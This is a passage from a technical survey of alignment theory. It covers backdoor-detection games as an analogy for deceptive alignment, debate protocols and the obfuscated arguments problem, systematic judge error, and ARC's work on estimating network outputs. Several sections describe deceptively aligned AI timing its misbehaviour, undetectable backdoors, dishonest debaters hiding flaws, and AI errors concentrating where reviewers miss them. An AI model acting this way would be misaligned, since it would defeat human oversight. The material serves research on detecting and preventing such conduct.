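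Worst-case demands can also be impossible to meet for reasons unrelated to safety. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on Christiano's ideas, describes a model that attacks people if its input contains the solution to a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle is hard enough, no tester can produce the dangerous input and penalise the model for its response, even if they fully understand the model's rule. The remedy is to let testers describe a bad input without finding it, so that "any input that solves this puzzle" would count against the model. The notes say that trainers might still be unable to produce a model that passes this version of the test. As a fallback, they suggest building a fast detector for catastrophes that may raise a few false alarms.

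### The backdoor game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which the defender is a detector of roughly this kind. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on a secret trigger and on almost no other input. The better-known attacks on image classifiers change the image instead of the model. The original model corresponds to a cooperative AI, the backdoored model to a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger to an input on which it misbehaves. The attacker therefore corresponds to the training process. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that an attacker with no limits always wins, but that any particular limit may be unrealistic.

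The game uses a class F of functions that read n bits and output 0 or 1, and an error budget ε.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It is *valid* if it disagrees with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
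4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender, who can read the whole function and see random examples of its behaviour, accepts or rejects.

The defender should accept the original function and reject the backdoored one. The defender wins automatically if the coin selects an f* that is not valid. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

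Judging a given input is easier for the defender than inspecting a model in advance. Goldwasser, Kim and others showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model will reveal. ARC argues that judging inputs one at a time is enough for the analogy, because developers can monitor an AI while it runs.

The attacker is again shorthand for an order of quantifiers. There must be a single defender's strategy that works for every D and f, on average over a randomly chosen trigger, even when f* is the worst possible for that trigger.

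### What the random trigger does

Threshold functions illustrate the rules. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and let each function output 0 below some cutoff and 1 from the cutoff upwards. (The paper's definition uses strings of n bits, which can be read as binary fractions.) Suppose the attacker starts with a cutoff of 0.5 and has an error budget of 0.01. Moving the cutoff changes the output only on inputs between its old and new positions, so the new cutoff must lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The attacker can change the output on a random trigger only if the trigger falls in this range, which happens about 2% of the time. If the attacker could choose the trigger, a valid backdoor would always exist. For example, moving the cutoff to 0.51 would change the output on 0.505.

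The defender can win 99% of games whether the trigger is random or chosen by the attacker. After any valid move, the trigger lies within 0.01 of the new cutoff, which the defender can see. A defender who rejects every input within 0.01 of the cutoff therefore catches all valid backdoors and raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary inputs. Since the coin selects an ordinary input half the time, this defender loses 1% of games. A random trigger only helps a defender who accepts everything, who wins 99% of games when the trigger is random but 50% when the attacker chooses it.

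Other classes do need the rule. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions that output 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on all the others, with all strings equally likely. If the attacker could choose the trigger, or choose f after seeing it, the attacker could let f output 1 on the trigger and let f* output 1 on some other random string. The backdoored function f* would then output 0 on the trigger. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random string, together with an unrelated random input, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

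Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f first, and f will almost certainly output 0 on a random trigger. The only possible f* is then the function that outputs 1 on the trigger. The defender will almost always win by rejecting every input that produces a 1.

### When defence is possible

Christiano and colleagues found that a defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if ε is small enough compared with 1/d, where d is the class's *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Threshold functions have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single input either way, but none of them outputs 1 on one number and 0 on a larger one. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

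The best confidence a defender can guarantee is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε. Defence fails when ε is at least 1/d because the input distribution can be uniform over d inputs that the class can label in every way. The attacker labels these inputs at random and then flips the trigger's label. The flip is valid because it changes the function on only 1/d of the inputs, and the defender sees random labels with or without it.

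When ε is much smaller, the defender can reconstruct what the original function would have done. The defender collects examples of the given function's behaviour, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably misses the inputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the given function.

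Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. Each sample of about 200,000 examples includes a changed input at most a fifth of the time. A known learning method predicts new outputs from that many examples with an error rate of at most 0.05%. Christiano and colleagues' bounds then imply that the defender wins at least about 99.8% of games if it takes enough votes.

But this learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired confidence, provided that ε is below some fixed polynomial fraction. They compare this with *efficient PAC (probably approximately correct) learnability*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples. Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable,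 because the defender can use the efficient learner in the voting strategy. Under two cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, because the attacker can scramble a circuit so that no efficient defender can tell whether it treats one input specially.

Some classes are defendable but not learnable. One consists of 2ⁿ randomly chosen functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender wins trivially. Christiano and colleagues repaired this example by allowing one exception in each function, which the defender can look up, but they still considered it contrived. They describe a central challenge as finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. As in Gowers's principle, the word "natural" makes this request less well posed than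 the rest of the paper. But they also name a candidate, the class of polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with n. Other theorists had already shown that this class is not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard. The remaining question, whether the class is efficiently defendable, has a definite answer.

A defence for this class would probably have to look at how the function works. The authors have one such defence for decision trees, which compute an output by checking single bits in sequence. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the checks on the suspicious input's path. A change that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path, and ordinary inputs rarely take one. Formulas are harder to defend. Thomas Read found one that differs from a simple formula on a single input, although every gate in it receives each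 possible combination of bits at least an eighth of the time. A defender who looked for unusual activity at the gates would find none without first rewriting the formula.

ARC prefers such defences for a safety reason. A deceptively aligned AI would decide when to misbehave by reasoning carefully about whether it was still in training, so its trigger would not be random. The voting strategy relies on a random trigger. It also learns a new model from scratch, which could reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive. ARC concludes that the strategy probably exploits a flaw in the analogy.

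It suggests other ways to restrict the attacker. For example, the rules could require the original function to come from training on a dataset, limit how much computation the attacker can use, or let the attacker choose any trigger that satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. They could also let the defender see every step of the attacker's computation, much as developers can watch their model train. This would help considerably with scrambled circuits, because the attacker builds them with a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily find the trigger.

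### Limits on debaters

More computing power helps the defender in the backdoor game, but in *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, assuming too much computing power on both sides hides a weakness. In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a person judges who is right. Each round narrows the dispute to a smaller question, until the question is simple enough for the judge to settle. Geoffrey Irving and others proved in 2018 that such a debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, but their proof allowed both debaters unlimited computation.

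Unlimited computation seems to help a dishonest debater, but it also gives the honest one abilities that no real system has. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let x be the product of two large random primes, and suppose a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Fast tests show that it is not, so both debaters know that the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater must choose an interval to dispute, but finding the right one amounts to factoring x. A debater with unlimited computation would do this, while a realistic one loses. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it had also appeared in earlier experiments.

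*Doubly-efficient debate* (2023) avoids the problem by removing the recursive narrowing. An honest debater with limited computation can always win, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing and changes who has to find the flaw. It works as follows.

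1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q subquestions.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subquestions.
4. These imply a new probability for the original question. The prover gains in proportion to the gap between the estimator's two probabilities if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.
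5. The prover picks a subquestion, and the process repeats with higher stakes. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover can do no better than pick a subclaim at random. It will usually pick a true one, for which the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the error falls to one point. The estimator does not need to find the flaw, because the prover cannot find a serious error in the estimator's probabilities.

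The main theorem has two parts with different assumptions. In both, d is the number of levels of subquestions and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.

- **Completeness.** If some allowed prover can answer every subquestion correctly, and its way of splitting the question is stable, then an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful. This holds for all but a small fraction of questions.
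- **Soundness.** For every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to Pr[the prover is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is an error that the estimator can make smaller by computing more.

Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest prover lose but cannot help a dishonest one win. The order of the quantifiers also matters. The estimator comes after the prover because Brown-Cohen and colleagues build it by consulting the prover's strategy many times. They limit its computation only relative to the prover's, and the limit grows with q·2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subquestions. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subquestions and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small.

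A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of those studies. If a quarter of them, chosen at random, were wrong, each would have a 25% chance of error and the majority would always flip, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its q steps to be true is more fragile. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is false, each step has a 1/q chance of error but the argument always fails, so ρ is at least q.

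Even with stability, the guarantee can require a lot of computation. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is about one in four million. The error η must be even smaller, so the factor 1/η² alone exceeds ten trillion.

The definition of stability has already changed once. An earlier version used conditional probabilities (the chance that one answer is wrong given the others), which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theorists at Berkeley and Austin and the last three authors listed on the July 2026 version, found the error and fixed it by using each answer's overall probability of being wrong instead.

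| Protocol | Limits on the debaters | What the honest side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | None | The ability to find any flaw, however well hidden |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | The honest debater can win with limited computation | A complete written argument that a person could check |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover | Answers to all subquestions and a stable way of splitting the question |

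Real arguments may often fail the stability condition. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published before the correction, says most computations probably have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might begin by spelling out what a vague question means, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows. The list calls for a formal version of the idea that accidental mistakes do less damage than intentional ones.

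### When the judge is wrong

All these theorems treat human judgment as the final authority, but people make mistakes. If the mistakes are random, a majority vote can correct for them. Suppose each judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of 101 judges will then be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 questions. But if the judges all share a misconception, adding more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

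In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) instead assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Suppose ε is one in a thousand. If an argument depended on ten randomly chosen questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be at most 1%. But debaters choose their questions, and an opponent could choose ten that people get wrong, so a guarantee for random questions gives little protection.

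This can happen without any debater intending it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also point out in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators have biases that can lead to systematic errors, which is a reason to expect shared mistakes in the first place.

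We don't know where people make such errors, so Irving lets one debater choose. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Before they start, Bob picks at most a fraction ε of all the questions and may replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If both have unlimited computation, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every possible set of errors of that size.

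The rule is incomplete unless it specifies which questions the fraction is measured over. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from the possibly very strange ones that trained debaters would ask them. People might be wrong about only one ordinary question in a thousand, yet nearly all the debaters' questions could be among those they get wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. Whichever questions are used, the claim that people are rarely wrong remains an assumption.

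Bob's set would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting it each time so that its answers stay consistent. Random questions can test whether the copy objects too often. This scheme would require Bob to have thought through his objections in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid that.

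Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, doubted that anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions have no known correct answer. He also worried that Bob had become too strong. Suppose the judge were an infallible machine that could determine whether any computer program eventually stops, and Alice and Bob were debating one program. Bob could replace every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Alice could then win only if she could have proved her case without the judge. If this analogy is right, the protocol could reject true claims for reasons that have little to do with human error.

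Asked about measurement, Irving said that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes check a sample of answers. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second method "isn't amazing", and it would base the level of protection on how high ε could go while debate stayed useful.

### Assumptions about what adversaries can compute

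Limiting an adversary's computation matters only if some problems are then too hard for the adversary to solve. Hard problems can help the adversary as well as the side that researchers want to win. The difficulty of breaking a cipher protects the sender of a message, but the difficulty of factoring protects the dishonest debater, and the difficulty of unscrambling a circuit protects the attacker in the backdoor game. Whoever poses a problem should therefore state which hardness assumptions it uses and which side they favour.

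It should also use the weakest assumptions that are sufficient, as the recent fate of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) illustrates. *3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed ETH, the much stronger assumption that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. Theorists used ETH to derive many lower bounds on the time needed to solve other problems.

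In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the hypothesis is false, and OpenAI published the proof with a machine-checked version. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. But the fraction shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is still one half when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

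Every result that assumed ETH, or a stronger version called SETH, has lost its support, though Fortnow stresses that these results may still be true. For example, theorists now need another argument that finding k mutually connected points in a network takes roughly as long as trying every group of k points. The algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP remains open.

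The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has no practical use for an attacker. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. Public challenges like those Naor recommends could not have shown through this algorithm that the hypothesis was false, because nobody could publish a puzzle large enough for the algorithm to beat exhaustive search. ETH had also stood for 27 years, which did not guarantee that it was true.

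The theorems about backdoors and prover-estimator debate do not depend on ETH. The result on scrambled circuits assumes that a strong form of program obfuscation is possible and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Both assumptions could still hold if 3-SAT had an algorithm faster than 2^(cn), because its running time could still grow faster than any polynomial. The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate needs no hardness assumption, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator's computation only with the prover's.

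## How large should problem instances be, and how should they be chosen?

OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, which refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, beats exhaustive search only on inputs too large for any computer to hold. A theorem about how computation grows with input size can therefore be true and have no bearing on the inputs people have. Whoever poses a problem must choose whether to grant unlimited computing power, ask how the required computation grows with instance size, or fix one size and measure. They must also choose whether the instances are worst cases picked by an opponent, drawn at random from a distribution, or trained networks. The safety concern is about trained networks of particular sizes, and theorists can prove very little about those.

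### Unlimited computing power

*Unbounded analysis*, an article from Arbital, a former website about mathematics and alignment, uses the history of computer chess to argue for assuming unlimited computing power. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that seemed to play chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play the game. He reasoned that gears could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess position dictates the next move.

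In *Programming a computer for playing chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) chose chess partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined. He also had the idea, which Poe lacked, that a program could follow every legal sequence of moves to its end and pick the move with the best result that the opponent can't prevent. The number of sequences is finite, because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could list them all. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. It needed further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move.

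Shannon's perfect player was useless as software, but it settled what a chess program has to compute. According to *Unbounded analysis*, people who can't describe a solution even for an infinitely fast computer are still confused about what work needs doing. The article imagines a philosopher who writes a formal-looking paper about the "ideal goodness" of chess moves. The philosopher doesn't notice that nobody has defined this goodness until a program needs a function to compute it.

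The author of a complete specification also can't deny what follows from it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that uses unlimited computation to maximise a reward signal. Critics noticed that such an agent would try to take over whatever delivers its rewards. Because the definition was complete, nobody could reply that Hutter had meant a different agent.

But unlimited computing power can remove the difficulty that made a problem interesting. For example, consider how an agent could trust a successor it has designed to keep the same goals. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, it can check by running the simulation. This requires the agent to be larger than its successor, so the answer doesn't cover agents that build successors as capable as themselves. The article treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign and recommends turning whatever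 the paper simplified away into a new requirement.

It also concedes that such answers may not hold under realistic limits on computation. This has already happened with debate, where the 2018 theorem relied on an honest debater with unlimited computation. ARC now studies how to find a neural network's average output over some set of inputs, which would be trivial with unlimited computation because a computer could run the network on all of them.

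### Growth, fixed sizes and the source of instances

Complexity theorists avoid this by asking how the computation required grows with the instance size n. Their theorems hold for any reasonable computer, but they ignore constant factors and cover whole families of instances. A particular instance may still have some regularity that makes it easy, as *10 quick takes about AGI* points out. If the size is fixed instead, anyone can measure which of two programs does better on networks 256 neurons wide, but the result guarantees nothing at width 257. The theory of growth doesn't help with a fixed size. Perfect chess on an ordinary board, for example, counts as a constant-time problem because the number of positions never changes.

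Worst-case instances give the strongest guarantees, but they often make the task impossible, since someone could have scrambled the network cryptographically. Random instances allow theorems about averages. Trained networks also come from a distribution, but nobody has a usable mathematical description of it.

### Random networks that are worth asking about

Some distributions of problem instances make a question pointless. ARC chose reversible circuits for the no-coincidence conjecture because the output of a random ordinary circuit tends not to depend on its input. Random neural networks can have the same problem, and Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which ones do.

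Each neuron in their networks computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed *activation function* σ to it. The weights are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers. Take two different inputs, and let k be the correlation between the signals they produce at some layer. In a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer is

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on describe σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials for working with Gaussian variables, and a₀ is simply the average of σ(z). Dunbar and Aaronson prove that if σ is not a straight line, applying C over and over drives k towards a single value. That value is 0 exactly when C(0) = 0, which means exactly when E[σ(z)] = 0.

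The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, fails this test because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a deep network they become almost indistinguishable. A network that gives nearly the same output for every input will almost never produce any particular rare output, so there is no coincidence to explain.

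Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU repairs it, and small correlations then shrink by about 27% per layer. The S-shaped function tanh passes the test as it is. (Aaronson gives the constant as 1/√π in his talk and says that the usual sigmoid function qualifies. But the standard sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1, so its average can't be 0.)

The result leaves out effects that shrink like 1/n² as the width n grows, and it generally requires a width exponential in the depth. Even then, it shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. This difference could matter because the argument that a property is astronomically rare multiplies the probabilities of exponentially many nearly independent events.

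The number of inputs matters too. Dunbar and Aaronson restate the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input makes every output negative. If a random network behaved like a random function, each of the 2ⁿ inputs would make every output negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the network would have the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. A verifier that accepted every network with the property could not then reject 99% of random networks. The conjecture as printed therefore seems to fail for a reason unrelated to explanation. The version in Aaronson's talk has 2n input bits and n outputs, so about 2ⁿ inputs should make every output negative, and having none would be as rare as in ARC's circuits.

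### From half-spaces to wide random networks

More recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concerns estimating a network's average output. The standard method is to run the network on N random inputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. ARC looks for *mechanistic estimates*, which an algorithm deduces from the weights without running the network on random inputs, and wants them to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a series of increasingly difficult instances.

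The simplest problem is geometric. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, the set of points on its side of a flat boundary through the origin. The task is to estimate the probability that another random direction lies in all k half-spaces. For ten half-spaces, the probability would be 1 in 1,024 if the directions were exactly perpendicular, but they are not, which shifts the answer. ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time and keeps the best low-degree polynomial approximation. A similar method works for random logical formulas and for permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s. ARC had no general solution for half-spaces drawn from a lopsided distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

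The next rung is wide random MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of stacked layers). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with n neurons in every layer and Gaussian random weights and inputs. An algorithm has to read the weights of one particular network and estimate its average output over random inputs. The researchers average over networks only when they score the algorithm, whereas most theory about random networks fixes an input and averages over networks.

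The right distribution of instances depends on the question, and for this one the preference between activation functions is reversed. ReLU works well, but tanh makes the problem trivial unless the researchers add random offsets to the neurons. Without offsets, negating the input negates the output, so the average output is exactly zero.

The algorithm is a form of *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, including how three or more neurons vary together.

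1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all the others are 0.
2. Multiply by a layer's weights, which changes the cumulants according to an exact formula.
3. Apply the activation function and estimate the new cumulants with a series, keeping only its largest terms.
4. Repeat for each layer and report the mean of the output.

For example, if the sum entering a neuron is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its average after ReLU is s/√(2π), which the algorithm can calculate without running the network on any input.

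Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate, but n neurons have nᵈ cumulants of order d. To compete with N samples, the algorithm in *Competing with sampling* tracks cumulants up to the largest order d for which nᵈ is less than N. For width n = 256 and N = 70,000, d is 2, because 256² is 65,536 and 256³ is almost 17 million. The algorithm then tracks means, variances and covariances. At width 1,024, the same N allows only d = 1, because 1,024² is over a million.

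This rule is a first approximation. Wu and colleagues later found that the squared error shrinks like 1/nᵈ as the width n grows. By that estimate, matching ten million samples at width 256 would take third-order cumulants, whereas the rule gives d = 2. Their analysis also shows that, leaving aside constant factors and depth, second-order tracking at width 256 takes about as much compute as 256 samples and is about as accurate as 65,536 samples.

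They proved that for any fixed depth, the best version of the algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and an ε² no larger than about 1/n². Once the network is wide enough, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width n.

Studying growth also helped Wu and colleagues write a better program. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, which shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron does not. Cutting the series short is therefore safe for pairs of different neurons but not when the same neuron appears twice. They handle repeated neurons separately and, for odd orders, also track one extra number from the next order up. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped falling with width, and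 the program could no longer compete with sampling at width 256.

### Where depth defeats the method

With the corrections, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. They also did poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more orders could increase the error.

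Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᵈ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Going from two hidden layers to eight would then multiply the squared error by 16 at second order and by 256 at fourth order. Sampling does not get worse with depth in this way. A contest on the same problem later changed the networks' width and depth. AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, a guide to the contest, explains that correlations between neurons accumulate from layer to layer, which ruins estimates that treat the neurons as independent.

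None of this contradicts the theorem, which fixes depth while width grows. But it means a problem statement with two measures of size has to specify which grows first. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit, or as the required accuracy increases on a network of fixed width.

The advantage is especially large for rare events, which are ARC's main interest. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron in the last layer would exceed a high threshold. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that.

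### Bringing in training

The third rung is a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. Its incoming weights are random, and training sets only its outgoing weights. ARC wants an estimator that works for every choice of outgoing weights, so the instances are random in the incoming weights and worst-case in the outgoing ones.

ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here. The method drops high-order cumulants because they are small when all the weights are random, but someone choosing the outgoing weights could make them the largest. Instead, the estimator receives an advice string containing tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial in its inputs. The tables fit in the advice if the hidden layer is wide enough. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider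 than the input, and was still looking for a faster way to handle other cases.

In another version of the problem, the outgoing weights come from a training run. A second algorithm reads the complete record of the run and must produce the advice in time proportional to the record's length. This closes a gap in the no-coincidence conjecture, which requires explanations to exist but does not require that anyone be able to find them.

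Recurrent networks with random weights are harder in a different way. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, and with enough steps and memory they can carry out any computation. ARC thinks interesting structure can arise by chance far more easily in random recurrent networks than in random MLPs, and suspects that solving this case could be major progress towards a method for networks in general.

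*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) strategy as a bet on first developing good methods for random networks and then working out how to adapt them with each step of training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post about the paper by Wu and colleagues, compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and training as the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

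There is some reason to expect methods for random networks to help with trained ones. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them gradually, so a method that follows the whole process needs to work at the start. Wu and colleagues also suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part. Methods for random networks might then handle the random part.

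But training creates the structure that makes a network useful or dangerous, and random networks have almost none of it. ARC itself notes that the explanation might as well be empty on the two lowest rungs. Success there shows that an algorithm can keep track of probabilities, but not that it can find or use an explanation. Extending the result to higher rungs requires a separate argument.

A little evidence comes from partly trained networks. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using mechanistic estimates of the error instead of samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the method may be less efficient because its estimates have good guarantees only for random networks. It is hard to tell whether this explanation is right, because the method also does poorly on random networks this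 narrow.

### Tiny trained networks

Researchers can also study trained networks that are as small as possible. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has ten weights and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are both positive, and their values depend on which of six regions contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four regions, the larger coefficient always favours the correct answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes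 only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

ARC's researchers estimated the accuracy of a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. They used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and their method was roughly as efficient as sampling.

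The next network they studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They identified what several of its 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compute similar maximums that exclude a different number. They used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But they could not turn their partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the neurons they had not explained have dense connections, and approximation errors become more serious as neurons get more complicated.

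The random MLPs with four hidden layers on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling have 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the small network, so the number of weights is not what makes the small network hard. Training may be the reason, but the small network is also recurrent and only 16 neurons wide, and ARC has not shown that it can match sampling on recurrent or narrow networks even when their weights are random. Trying the same methods on untrained networks of the same shape would help to separate these explanations.

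ARC's challenge on the 432-weight network asks for a method that matches sampling on average over many variants of the network, which researchers can make with little compute by adding random noise to its weights. A single fixed network would be a poor test because anybody could measure its accuracy in advance. A program that just prints "95.3%" would then have almost no error and use almost no compute. Networks trained from different random starting points would make a better test but take more compute to produce. ARC says it would consider a method that matched sampling on the 432-weight network a major research breakthrough.

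## What should count as a solution?

A test of success should accept real solutions and reject tricks, such as a program that prints "95.3%". Alignment researchers have used a person's judgment, a measurement or a proof as the test. The choice of test affects who can work on a problem without constantly consulting the people who posed it.

### Surviving every counterexample

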